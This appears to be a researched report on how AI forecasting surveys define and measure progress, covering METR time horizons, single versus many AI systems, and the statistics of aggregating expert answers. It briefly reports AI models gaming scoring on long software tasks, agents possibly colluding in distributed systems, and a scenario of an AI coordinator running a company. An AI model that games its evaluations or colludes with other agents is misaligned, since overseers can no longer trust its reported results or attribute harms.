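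The 2018 definition also sets no limit on cost. If a translator charges $30 for a job and an AI system would cost $3,000 to run, the system still counts as able to do the task. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition caps the cost of running the AI at five times the cost of equivalent human labour, or $150 in this case, so the system would not count.

The 2018 survey counts physical work because people do it for pay. The Forecasting Research Institute excludes it and asks about 90 percent of the non-physical tasks in each occupation. In the ten-task economy, excluding care would raise AI's share from 90 to 100 percent without any improvement in AI.

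Feasibility is also harder to observe than adoption of AI. Epoch AI's review points out that the strongest sign that AI can do a task is that someone has successfully automated it. A forecast about feasibility could come true years before there was such evidence, and in the meantime people could reasonably disagree about whether it had come true.

### The missing success rate

The 2018 wording doesn't specify how often AI has to succeed at a task. Neither the task share nor the probability level is a success rate. If a system drafts a sound contract on half of its attempts, one respondent might say it can draft contracts and another that it can't. The phrase "typical human" suggests that AI should fail no more often than people do, but people's error rates vary widely between tasks, and the survey gave respondents no figure.

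Small differences in reliability matter when tasks depend on one another. Suppose a project has ten steps that must all succeed, and nobody corrects mistakes. If failures are independent, a system that succeeds at each step 50 percent of the time finishes about one project in 1,000. At 80 percent it finishes 11 percent of projects, and at 99 percent it finishes 90 percent.

METR's measurements show how much the required success rate matters for software tasks. METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert, usually by paying skilled professionals to attempt it. It has the AI model attempt each task six times, then fits a curve that predicts the model's success rate from the human time. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50 percent success rate, and the 80 percent horizon is the length at which it predicts 80 percent. Both lengths are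 in human time, and AI is usually several times faster on the tasks it completes.

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50 percent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Its 80 percent horizon was 25 minutes, according to METR results posted on LessWrong (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). Requiring 80 percent success instead of 50 percent made the horizon about five and a half times shorter.

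METR uses a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that two points are enough to fix. The two published horizons therefore give an estimate for any other success rate p:

horizon at p = (50% horizon) × (80% horizon ÷ 50% horizon)^k, where k = ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) ÷ ln 4

The exponent k is 0 at 50 percent, 1 at 80 percent, about 1.6 at 90 percent and about 3.3 at 99 percent. The results for GPT-5 follow.

| Required success rate | Task length in human time | Basis |
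|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes | METR's estimate |
| 80% | 25 minutes | METR's estimate |
| 90% | About 9 minutes | Formula |
| 99% | About 30 seconds | Formula |

The last two rows are rough. METR doesn't publish a 99 percent horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. The curve may also have the wrong shape for short tasks. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that difficulty for AI barely increases as the time a task takes humans rises from 2 to 30 minutes. A model's success rate must be similar across that range, so a small change in the required success rate can move the horizon a long way. GPT-5's 80 percent horizon falls within this range.

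A model's chance of success varies between tasks, even when they are all as long as its 50 percent horizon. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So it could do about two thirds of these tasks if one success is enough, and about one third if it has to succeed every time.

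The difference is larger for a newer model on longer tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, an essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra (2026) looks at how Claude Opus 4.6 performed on 19 software tasks that take a person more than eight hours. The model solved 14 of them at least sometimes but only four reliably, so it can be counted as completing either 74 or 21 percent of the tasks, depending on the success rate required.

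### Time horizons in 2026

Horizons grew quickly during 2026. METR added Claude Opus 4.6 in February, and Cotra puts its 50 percent horizon at about 12 hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, had an 80 percent horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes in May, up from a record of 1.5 hours three weeks earlier. On the day METR added Mythos Preview, it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The model's 50 percent horizon is therefore probably around 16 hours or more, at least five times its 80 percent horizon.

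In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported 50 percent horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new set of harder tasks (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026), METR had published no 80 percent horizon for the newest models as of October, but the ratio between the 50 and 80 percent horizons has stayed roughly constant. If that ratio is still about five, a model with a 50 percent horizon of 27 hours would have an 80 percent horizon of about five hours.

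The exact lengths are uncertain. Cotra gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. One reason is a shortage of long tasks with known human times. The task set METR (2026) introduced in January had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of them. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculates that a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. Some successes are also doubtful. Metavert reports that, on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16 percent of the runs scored as successes because the AI had exploited the scoring instead of doing the task.

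The growth rate is more certain, since ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. Kinniment and colleagues estimate that horizons double about every 3.6 months. If a stricter success rate makes the horizon five and a half times shorter, growth at that pace would make up the difference in about nine months. Going from 50 to 99 percent success would take about two and a half years, based on the rough GPT-5 figures above. From 2019 to 2025 horizons doubled a little less than twice a year, and at that slower pace both delays would be almost twice as long.

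These delays are short compared with the 15 years between the 2018 medians for 50 and 90 percent of tasks, but they apply to well-defined software tasks, where AI is strong and improving fast. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. The Epoch AI article cites a finding that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter when AI operates a computer by looking at the screen, which would reduce a five-hour horizon to three to eight minutes.

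Ordinary office and research work may also be harder than the tests. METR's tasks are self-contained, and it compares AI with someone new to a project, such as a freelance contractor, who would need longer than an experienced colleague. METR has found that AI does worse on messier tasks and scores substantially lower when the assessment covers the overall quality of the work and not only what a program can check. According to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), 80 percent horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as an internal figure from OpenAI and 41 times as long as one from Google. Part of that gap may come from the extrapolation, since METR had not measured those horizons directly.

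## Many systems together or one broadly capable system

The 2018 questionnaire had two versions of its questions about 90 and 99 percent of human tasks, one about all AI systems together and one about a single broadly capable system. In the aggregate forecasts, the single system reaches these levels six to eight years later.

### The two definitions

Gruetzemacher and colleagues define narrow AI systems as "systems created specifically for a unique task or class of tasks" and a broadly capable system as "a single algorithm that can be used to achieve a wide variety of tasks". A program that only translates French into English is narrow, while one that also keeps accounts and plans delivery routes is broadly capable, although they don't specify how many tasks count as a wide variety.

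The "narrow" question asked respondents when AI systems could "collectively" do the given share of human tasks, and did not use the word "narrow". A single broadly capable system that could do 90 percent of human tasks would therefore meet the collective 90 percent threshold, even if no specialised system existed.

Suppose there are ten tasks and three AI systems. System A can do tasks 1 to 6, system B can do tasks 5 to 8, and system C can do only task 9. Together they can do nine of the ten tasks, or 90 percent, while the best single system can do 60 percent. Adding the separate shares of 60, 40 and 10 percent overstates the collective share, giving 110 percent, because it counts tasks 5 and 6 twice.

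"Collectively" could also include tasks that several systems do by working together. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a financial report that is beyond the ability of any one AI agent (a program that carries out a series of steps on its own). One agent searches for news and company filings, another extracts the figures, and a third runs code to analyse trends. A coordinating agent assigns the work and writes the summary. If such joint work counts, A, B and C might be able to do the tenth task together, although none can do it alone.

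### Why the collective date can't be later

Imagine that a single system first becomes able to do 90 percent of human tasks in 2050. It is then one of the AI systems in existence, so all AI systems together can do at least 90 percent too. They may have got there earlier, with different systems covering different tasks, but they can't get there later. With T for the year in which AI reaches a given task share:

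T(all systems together) ≤ T(one broadly capable system)

In every possible future, all AI systems together reach a given share of human tasks no later than a single system does. So for any year, the chance that all systems together have reached that share must be at least as high as the chance that a single system has. A consistent respondent will therefore never give a later date for all systems than for one, whether the probability level is 10, 50 or 90 percent. If every respondent is consistent, the median date for all systems will also be no later than the median date for one.

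The rule only compares dates for the same task share, so it doesn't determine whether one system will do 90 percent of tasks before all systems together do 99 percent. In the aggregate forecast, the 2018 respondents expected the first milestone about 17 years before the second.

The rule also depends on respondents taking the wording literally. The two questions appeared on the same page, and a respondent who saw one about a single system next to one about "AI systems" might have taken "AI systems" to mean only specialised systems. That respondent could consistently believe that a general system will do 99 percent of tasks by 2060 and that specialised systems never will.

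The medians and aggregate forecasts are consistent with the rule, but the means for 90 percent of tasks (65 years for all systems and 61 for one) are not. The cause could be misreading or the exclusion of "never" answers, which the team defined as anything above 5,000 years. Six people answered "never" for all systems and eight for a single system. Each mean is based on roughly 155 answers, so two people who answered about 420 years for all systems and "never" for one would be enough to reverse the order if everyone else gave the same date for both. Those two would need to have given longer answers for all systems if, as the medians suggest, many others put the single system later.

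### Transformation without a general system

The main argument for having both versions is that AI could transform society without any single system being general. Gruetzemacher and colleagues took this possibility from Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Drexler calls it Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS).

Drexler observes that AI systems already provide services such as translation and speech recognition. AI development is made up of tasks that humans do, so as AI becomes able to do more human tasks, it will also take over more of its own development. Some services will then build others, interpreting what a client wants, suggesting a design, testing it and monitoring the result. When no existing service covers a task, they can build one that does.

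Drexler pictures all possible tasks as a space and each service as a tile that covers part of it. Broader services are larger tiles, and gaps are services nobody has built yet. Eventually the tiles could cover almost everything people do, without any all-purpose agent. In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, slides from a January 2019 workshop, Drexler (2019) writes that "The 'C' in CAIS does the work of 'G' in AGI", meaning that comprehensive coverage by many services takes the place of generality in a single system.

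A survey that asked only about a single general system would miss the kind of transformation Drexler describes in Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS). His services can be narrow or broad, so the questionnaire's word "collectively" fits CAIS better than "narrow" does.

*Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), a blog post written after several conversations with Drexler, argues that specialised services probably couldn't compete with a unified system, because many complex tasks don't divide neatly. For example, the blogger had to keep Drexler's overall ideas in mind while writing the post, and it is hard to see how one service could do the understanding and another the writing. People also use the same mental faculties for most tasks. If many services need similar faculties, it may be more efficient to build one system that has them all.

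Drexler's report gives a partial answer to this question. Organic chemistry, financial management and mechanical engineering have little in common, so people learn them separately, and whoever coordinates a chemical plant needs only some of each. Even a network trained on a job that seems indivisible can divide the labour. Drexler describes a translation system with thousands of small "expert" networks, in which a managing component sent each fragment of a sentence to a few of them. During training, the experts specialised in different aspects of the text without anyone assigning them.

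Since then, developers have mostly followed the route the blogger expected. OpenAI published its paper on the GPT-2 language model a month after Drexler's report. Companies now usually train one large general model and adapt it to particular uses, because training a new model from scratch for every task would cost far more. Still, a separate question about many systems together is justified as long as they might reach a high share of tasks before any single system does. The blogger thought this likely, and expected services to replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before any unified system could do nearly all cognitive work.

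### Whether experts can judge specialised progress better

Gruetzemacher and colleagues also hoped that researchers who build specialised systems could forecast those systems' progress without imagining a general one. Past forecasts give some reason to doubt this. Hadshar, in an account written with the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a 2022 tournament in which 80 forecasters with strong track records and 89 experts worked in teams to make predictions about existential risks and wrote down their reasons. One team noted that AI for specific domains had been advancing "much more rapidly than many expert predictions".

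One argument for asking about many systems together is that mistakes about specialised systems come to light quickly. Researchers who underestimate translation software, for example, find out within a few years and can adjust. Nobody has yet had the chance to learn from a wrong forecast of when one system will be able to do 90 percent of human tasks.

This advantage probably shrinks as the share of tasks rises. A radiology researcher may know when software will read X-rays as well as a radiologist, but a forecast for 90 percent of all tasks also requires a view on plumbing, teaching and thousands of other jobs. At 99 percent, hardly any respondent can have expertise in more than a small part of the tasks.

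### Different risks

Separate dates would also be useful because the two routes carry different risks. Tomašev and colleagues point out that most safety methods deal with one AI system at a time. These methods suit a future in which one institution builds a general system and can test it before release. But general ability could emerge from what they call "patchwork AGI", a network of agents with complementary skills, none of them general on its own. It might have no clear moment of arrival, so people might not recognise it at once. The agents might collude, and if thousands of them contributed to a harm, it would be hard to establish who was responsible. Drexler says that advanced AI services could also empower bad actors and make products more addictive.

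The blogger argues that a collection of services may come to resemble a single agent anyway. If a chief executive can no longer improve on an AI system's advice, the company has little reason to keep a human in charge. It might let a coordinating system run everything, with an instruction such as "maximise shareholder value". According to the blogger, Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous.

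A LessWrong summary of *Reframing Superintelligence* accepts that the services together would look generally intelligent, but argues that they needn't behave like one agent with one goal. As game theory shows, a group may not act rationally as a whole even if every member is rational. This reply is stronger for services that compete with or check each other than for services under a single powerful coordinator.

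The 2018 dates can't show whether risks from AI services or risks from a powerful agent will come first, or how much time will separate them. Both definitions are about tasks and neither mentions goals, so a broadly capable system could be a program that does whatever job a user gives it and then stops.

### How much later the single system comes

The table shows how many years later the 2018 respondents expected a single system to reach each task share than all systems together.

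| Probability level | 90% of tasks, aggregate forecast | 90% of tasks, medians | 99% of tasks, aggregate forecast | 99% of tasks, medians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.9 | 5 | 6.2 | 5 |
| 50% | 8.4 | 7.5 | 6.0 | 0 |
| 90% | 10.1 | 10 | 2.5 | 1 |

In the aggregate forecast, the date by which AI has a 50 percent chance of being able to do 90 percent of human tasks is 34 percent further away for a single system than for many systems together. For 99 percent of tasks, it is only 12 percent further away. The relative difference also shrinks from 90 to 99 percent of tasks at the other two probability levels.

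One possible reason is that the last tasks require general ability in both versions. Many specialised systems together might do 90 percent of human tasks, but the next 9 percent might be rare, varied or unfamiliar work that nobody would build a dedicated system for. If only a general system could do that work, both versions would reach 99 percent when that system arrived. The "never" answers fit this explanation. The same fifteen people answered "never" for 99 percent of tasks in both versions, while for 90 percent, six people did so in one version and eight in the other.

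Rounding would produce much the same pattern. It probably explains why both medians for a 50 percent chance of AI doing 99 percent of tasks are 50 years. The medians for a 90 percent chance are 99 and 100 years, which both look like "about a century". Rounding matters less for nearer dates, where people are more likely to distinguish between 25 and 30 years.

Chance may also have affected the size of the gap. The median of 32.5 years for a single system to do 90 percent of tasks is almost certainly the midpoint between two people's answers, probably 30 and 35. With one fewer respondent, the median could have been 30 or 35, and the gap between it and the median for many systems together could have been 5 or 10 years instead of 7.5. The aggregate forecast depends less on any one person's round numbers, so its gap of 8.4 years is a better estimate.

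The same people answered both versions, so the best evidence would be the difference between each person's two dates. Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't report how many people gave identical dates and didn't test whether the gap was statistically significant. The results support a delay of several years at 90 percent of tasks, but they are too coarse to show whether the delay is really shorter at 99 percent.

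### The missing question about half of human tasks

Gruetzemacher and colleagues left out a 50 percent version of the single-system question because they did not think a broadly capable system would be "feasible for only 50% of human tasks". They seem to have expected that a system general enough to do half of all paid tasks could do many more.

Even if a system would jump straight to doing 90 percent of tasks, the question of when one system will be able to do 50 percent has an answer, because it would reach both thresholds on the same day. If respondents were consistent, their date for one system at 50 percent couldn't be earlier than their date for all systems together at 50 percent, or later than their date for one system at 90 percent. In the aggregate forecast, this puts it between 11.6 and 33.2 years after the survey, or between about 2030 and 2051. The team's assumption amounts to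 choosing a date near the late end of that range, and the survey has no data to check it.

General-purpose language models cast doubt on the assumption that a single general system would be able to do nearly all tasks from the start. They could attempt a wide range of tasks long before they could do most of them well. The same model can translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions, with uneven results. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) separates generality, the range of tasks a system can solve, from capability, the average difficulty of the tasks it can manage. A language model can have high generality and still fail at the harder tasks in almost every field. The share of tasks it can do could therefore pass through 50 percent on the way to 90.

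Systems can also fall between the two kinds in the survey. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) grades generality in levels. At level 1, a system masters one task, such as a game, and can't transfer the skill to anything else. At level 2, it masters a group of closely related tasks, such as board games, and at level 5 it can do the full range of human cognitive tasks. A system that can do half of all paid tasks would fall between levels 2 and 5.

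In the summer of 2018, it was easier to defend the assumption that specialised programs would spread until a breakthrough produced a system that learned new jobs as quickly as a person. Such a system might go from doing few tasks to doing nearly all of them in a short time. The assumption was reasonable because, as Drexler's report notes, separate networks still handled face recognition, image classification, Go and translation.

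That expectation could still prove partly correct. Once a company has paid for a general model, adapting it to one more task costs relatively little, so the step from 50 to 90 percent of tasks might be quick. Even then, it could take several years, and a question about 50 percent would have shown how many years respondents expected.

### What counts as one system

"A single algorithm" could mean one trained model, one product that does everything a user asks, or one method of training. Whether common AI setups count as a single algorithm depends on which of these is meant.

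| Arrangement | One trained model? | One system to its user? | One training method? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A language model that uses specialised tools | Only if the tools don't count | Yes | Only if the tools don't count |
| A team of agents that share one model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A coordinator that passes tasks to specialised models | No | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Separate models from one training method | No | No | Yes |

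A language model that uses a calculator seems to be one system, just as an accountant with a calculator is one worker. The case is less clear if the tool does the difficult part. Suppose a chemist asks a language model for the structure of a protein, and the model sends the request to a specialised program and returns the answer. The language model interpreted the request, but only the specialised program can predict the structure. If tools of any kind count as part of the system, a simple coordinator with access to every specialised program in the world would be broadly capable, and the forecast date for a single system would be almost the same as the date for many systems together.

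Some definitions of generality accept this result. *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) treats a system as general if outside users can ask it to perform a large number of tasks, regardless of how it does them internally. This definition is convenient for customers and for measuring task shares, but it removes most of the distinction that the 2018 survey was meant to draw.

A team of agents that share one model is a single algorithm on every reading in the table, but its members may be able to do more together than one of them can alone. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, have an economic model that shows what such a team gains and what it lacks. Their example has coders, who score 9 for coding and 1 for writing, and writers, who score the reverse. A team's competence is calculated from its members' average scores:

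competence = 2 ÷ (1/average coding score + 1/average writing score)

Competence stays low if the average for either skill is low. A coder who scores 9 for coding and 1 for writing has a competence of 1.8 when working alone. A coder and a writer together average 5 for both skills, so their competence is 5. A thousand copies of the coder have the same averages as one coder, so their competence is still 1.8. Copies of one AI model have this problem because they share weaknesses.

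Copies can still divide up a job that is too large for one of them. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) attributes the collective intelligence of human organisations mainly to parallel work, which overcomes the limits of any individual, and to diversity from specialisation. A team of copies can work in parallel but lacks much of that diversity, and it has to coordinate. Imas and colleagues cite tests from 2025 in which teams of language-model agents failed on 41 to 87 percent of tasks, for reasons such as losing context when one agent handed work to another. In other tests, adding agents lowered performance on step-by-step planning by 39 to 70 percent. A team of copies may therefore be able to do a larger or smaller share of tasks than the model alone.

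The last row of the table matters because "algorithm" often refers to a training method. One method might produce a radiology model from X-rays and a legal model from contracts. Neither model could do the other's work, but both would come from a single algorithm that people can use for a wide variety of tasks. Drexler's report distinguishes learning from competence. Even a perfectly general learning algorithm would need time, data and computing power to learn a particular task before it could do it. A respondent who was thinking of a training method could have given a much earlier date than one who imagined a single trained model.

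### "Unified" systems in forecasting tournaments

Forecasting questions often use the word "unified" to exclude loose collections of programs. In the 2022 tournament, participants predicted when the first "unified AI system" would meet four criteria. It had to pass a two-hour Turing test against judges who were trying to expose it, answer questions across many fields of expertise, and solve programming problems like those used in job interviews. It also had to learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge in the equivalent of at most 100 hours of play. Hadshar reports a median date of 2060 from the skilled forecasters and 2046 from the experts.

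After the tournament, participants estimated the probability of AGI by 2070. This time the definition referred to "AI systems" in the plural and was met if cheap systems could fully substitute for human labour, or if AI transformed the world to a similar degree. The median estimate was 13 percent among skilled forecasters and 25 percent among experts. Both groups thus expected a unified system much earlier than a collection of systems. This doesn't contradict the ordering rule, because the tasks are different, and a system can pass four tests and still be far from replacing all human labour. More people also answered the later question, and they had no incentive to be accurate.

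Metaculus, a website where members of the public make forecasts, requires a "unified" system to be integrated enough to explain the reasoning behind its answers, for example, or report its progress while it assembles a model. A set of subsystems put together just to meet the criteria doesn't count. At the end of October 2025, the combined estimate for *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) was October 2027, and the estimate for a related question with stricter criteria was June 2033. Both questions require a unified system, so the difference of more than five years comes from the tasks.

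The Metaculus condition would exclude a chess program and a translation program that share only a menu. It is harder to apply to a language model that sends chess positions to a separate chess program. The language model could report the move and give a sensible reason for it, even if it had no access to the calculation that produced the move.

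## How answers are turned into a timeline

Respondents to the 2018 survey gave three dates for each scenario. To produce a forecast with a probability for every year, Gruetzemacher and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's dates, took the median of the curves, and drew a confidence band around it. Some of their choices in this process change the forecast dates by years.

### Fitting a curve to three dates

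The team used the gamma distribution, a common choice for waiting times. It gives the chance that an event has happened within t years as:

F(t) = 1/Γ(k) × ∫ u^(k−1) e^(−u) du, with u running from 0 to t/θ

The curve has two adjustable numbers, the shape k and the scale θ, which is in years. Γ(k) is a constant that makes the curve level off at 100 percent. When k is a whole number, the formula describes the wait for k random events that happen one after another and take θ years each on average. A respondent who thought AI needed three more breakthroughs, each about nine years after the last, would have a gamma curve with a shape of 3 and a scale of 9. For a shape of 3, the formula simplifies to:

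F(t) = 1 − e^(−x) × (1 + x + x²/2), where x = t/θ

Suppose someone gives 10, 25 and 50 years as the times by which the chance reaches 10, 50 and 90 percent. These are the median answers for 90 percent of tasks and all AI systems together. A shape of 3 and a scale of 9.35 years fit them well. At 25 years, x is 2.67, e^(−x) is 0.069 and the bracket is 7.25, so the chance is 1 − 0.50, or 50 percent. The curve gives 9.4 percent at 10 years and 90.2 percent at 50 years.

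A computer finds the shape and scale by least squares. It looks for the values that make this sum as small as possible:

(F(10% date) − 0.1)² + (F(50% date) − 0.5)² + (F(90% date) − 0.9)²

The sum can't always get close to zero, because the two adjustable numbers, shape and scale, can match any two of the dates but usually not all three. Changing the scale only stretches the curve along the time axis, so the shape alone determines the ratios between the dates.

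| Shape | 50% date ÷ 10% date | 90% date ÷ 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.6 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 1.9 | 1.7 |

In every gamma curve, the ratio of the 50 percent date to the 10 percent date is larger than the ratio of the 90 percent date to the 50 percent date. Answers of 10, 25 and 50 years have ratios of 2.5 and 2.0, close to those of a gamma curve with a shape of 3. The median answers for half of human tasks were 5, 10 and 28.5 years, with ratios of 2.0 and 2.85, so no gamma curve fits them well. A curve that matches the first two dates reaches 90 percent probability after 17.6 years, 11 years too early. A curve that matches the last two reaches 10 percent probability after about two years instead of five. The least-squares fit has a shape of about 3 and a scale of about 3.9 years, which gives dates of roughly 4.3, 10.5 and 20.9 years.

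Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found many such cases in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, which used the same curve and least-squares rule. When a gamma curve couldn't match all three answers, the fitted curve tended to match two and be largely unaffected by the third, which was always the 10 or the 90 percent answer. One respondent gave a 90 percent chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98 percent, which reduced the chance of a longer wait from one in ten to one in several thousand.

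The rule allows this because it treats a gap between 90 and 95 percent like a gap between 50 and 55, although going from 90 to 95 halves the remaining doubt. Adamczewski recommends measuring error with log loss instead, which penalises mistakes near 0 and 100 percent more heavily. Adamczewski also tried flexible curves that pass through all three answers exactly. Neither change affected the combined forecast much, perhaps because most of the original fits were acceptable.

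### Taking the median of all the curves

Gruetzemacher and colleagues combined the respondents' curves by taking the median probability at each date. They could instead have chosen a probability and taken the median of the dates at which the curves reach it. Adamczewski points out that both methods give the same answer because the curves only rise.

If each fitted curve passed exactly through the respondent's three answers, the aggregate forecast would match the median answers. For half of human tasks, the median answers are 5, 10 and 28.5 years, but the aggregate forecast is 3.4, 11.6 and 28.4 years. The differences must come from the curve fitting or from small differences in which answers the team included at each stage. The published aggregate lies almost exactly on a gamma curve with a shape of 1.8 and a scale of 8 years, even though no gamma curve fits the median answers. The aggregate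 forecast gives a 10 percent chance of arrival by 2021, rather than by 2023 as in the median answers, which matters to anyone planning for early arrival.

The AI Impacts surveys combine respondents' curves by taking the mean probability at each date. To illustrate, the table gives the approximate probability that each of the five invented respondents from the start of this report would assign to AI doing 90 percent of human tasks by each of three dates.

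| Years from now | Ana | Boris | Chen | Dora | Emil | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 15% | 10% | 2% | 2% | 10% | 16% |
| 25 | 97% | 65% | 50% | 20% | 5% | 50% | 47% |
| 50 | 100% | 96% | 90% | 65% | 10% | 90% | 72% |

The mean is higher than the median after ten years because Ana is so confident, and lower after 50 years because Emil is so doubtful. The median therefore gives a steeper curve, with a later 10 percent date and an earlier 90 percent date. Adamczewski found this pattern in the 2023 data for every milestone examined, from truck driving to the automation of all occupations.

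The two methods usually give similar 50 percent dates. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress: Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers*, applied both to a 2019 survey and got nearly the same 50 percent year. Comparing the 2018 survey with the AI Impacts surveys is therefore safer at 50 percent than at 10 or 90 percent, where part of any difference comes from the methods used to calculate the dates.

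It is unclear which method is better. Adamczewski uses the median but has "very low" confidence that it improves on the mean. One objection to the mean is that it barely changes when a small probability becomes much smaller. If two people say 1 and 10 percent, the mean is 5.5 percent, and if the first says 0.1 percent instead, the mean only falls to 5.05 percent. Taking the geometric mean of their odds and converting it back to a probability would give a drop from 3.2 to 1.0 percent. But that method fails on this kind of data because a single probability of zero makes the whole group's figure zero, and many respondents' curves are indistinguishable from zero in the early years.

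Zhang and colleagues used a third method, drawing one gamma curve from the median shape and median scale parameters across respondents. They chose it because earlier research had found it more accurate and because outliers affect it less. It also gave a steeper curve than the mean did.

### What the confidence band covers

The bands around the 2018 curves, which come from the bootstrap described earlier, are much narrower than the range of expert opinion, though they are easy to mistake for it. With 157 respondents, a 95 percent band around a median runs from about the 42nd to the 58th percentile of individual answers, so more than four fifths of respondents fall outside it.

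A larger survey has a narrower bootstrap band even if its respondents disagree just as much. Adamczewski found that a band containing 95 percent of the individual curves in the 2023 AI Impacts data would cover almost the entire chart, and therefore recommends shading the middle half of the curves instead. When answers about automating all tasks and all occupations are combined, the middle half spans probabilities from 1 to 60 percent for 2048, a much wider range than a bootstrap band shows.

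### Averaging the dates

The 2018 preprint also reports the mean of the raw dates, without any curves. The table shows the means in years for three of the five scenarios.

| Scenario | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of tasks, all AI systems together | 33.7 | 65.2 | 184.2 |
| 90% of tasks, one broadly capable system | 27.9 | 60.6 | 146.4 |
| 99% of tasks, all AI systems together | 41.8 | 78.1 | 174.8 |

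The impossible order noted earlier, with a single system ahead of all AI systems together, appears in every column, not only at the 50 percent level. In the last column, AI also reaches 99 percent of tasks almost ten years before it reaches 90 percent, which is impossible too.

Each mean is based on roughly 155 answers, so a single answer of 5,000 years adds about 32 years to it. If the same respondent had answered 5,001 years, the team would have treated the answer as "never" and left it out. The mean would then have fallen by about 32 years, even though the respondent was slightly more sceptical.

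The scenarios also exclude different people. Nine respondents answered "never" for 99 percent of tasks but not for 90 percent with all AI systems together, so they could count towards the first row of the table but not the third. If their answers in the last column of the first row averaged 1,000 years, they would account for about 58 of the 184 years shown there.

In the 2023 AI Impacts data, Adamczewski reports that the median time until a 50 percent chance of all occupations being automated is 70 years, while the mean is 784,000 years. The AI Impacts team had recorded "never" as 100 million years, and three such answers among fewer than 400 would be enough to produce that mean.

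### Respondents who answered "never"

The number of "never" answers in 2018 rose with the difficulty of the scenario, from five for half of human tasks to 15 for 99 percent. Those 15 people were 9 percent of the 164 who finished the survey.

The questionnaire had no "never" option, so the team counted a respondent as answering "never" if any of their answers exceeded 5,000 years. Some respondents confirmed in the comments that they meant "never" when they gave very large numbers. The cut-off came from Müller and Bostrom's earlier poll, which didn't accept longer dates and let people choose "never" instead. Someone who answered 30, 200 and 10,000 years would count as "never" despite giving even odds of it happening within 200 years.

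Gruetzemacher and colleagues dropped these answers from the calculations, so the published dates reflect only the views of respondents who think AI will eventually reach the task share in question. The 2068 date for 99 percent of tasks, for example, excludes the 15 most sceptical respondents.

The effect of excluding these 15 people depends on how the survey combines its answers. If the team had kept them and ranked their answers as later than everyone else's, the median for 99 percent of tasks would be the answer about 55 percent of the way up the remaining list instead of 50 percent. That might still be 50 years, since so many people gave round numbers. If the team had averaged everyone's probabilities, with these 15 people at zero, the average could never rise above 91 percent. It would reach 90 percent only once everyone else was 99 percent sure on average, which could be centuries later.

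The AI Impacts team keeps "never" answers by replacing them with a number of years. In 2022 it used the longest time any other respondent had given, and in 2023 it used 100 million years. Grace and colleagues report that the exact number made no difference to the 2023 analysis. This is expected when averaging probabilities, because someone who expects an event in 100 million years gives it practically no chance of happening this century.

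Keeping these answers doesn't fully solve the problem, because every gamma curve eventually reaches 100 percent. A respondent who thinks there is a 70 percent chance that AI will ever do 99 percent of human tasks can give a 10 and a 50 percent date, but has no true 90 percent date. Zhang and colleagues warn that the far ends of such curves therefore need careful interpretation.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

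The dates for the five scenarios in 2018 all come from fixed-probability questions, which give a probability and ask for a year. Fixed-year questions do the reverse. The questionnaire published by AI Impacts (2022) uses both types for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The fixed-probability version asks how many years it will take for the probability of HLMI to reach 10, 50 and 90 percent, and the fixed-year version asks how likely HLMI is in 10, 20 and 40 years.

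Both versions ask for three points on the same curve, so a consistent person would describe the same curve in either one. To test for this consistency, the AI Impacts team randomly assigns each respondent one version for the whole questionnaire. Any large difference between the groups then comes from the format rather than from who answered.

Adamczewski gives the median answers about HLMI from 2023.

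| Fixed-probability group | Median answer | Fixed-year group | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance | 5 years | In 10 years | 10% |
| 50% chance | 20 years | In 20 years | 30% |
| 90% chance | 50 years | In 40 years | 50% |

The fixed-year group's dates are twice as far away as the fixed-probability group's at both levels where the groups can be compared directly. Its median date is 10 years away instead of 5 for a 10 percent chance, and 40 years away instead of 20 for a 50 percent chance. The fitted curves also differ by a factor of two, reaching 50 percent at 34 and 17 years. For the job of retail salesperson, the fixed-year group's median answer was a 50 percent chance within 20 years, but only about 15 percent of the fixed-probability group gave a 50 percent date 20 or more years away.

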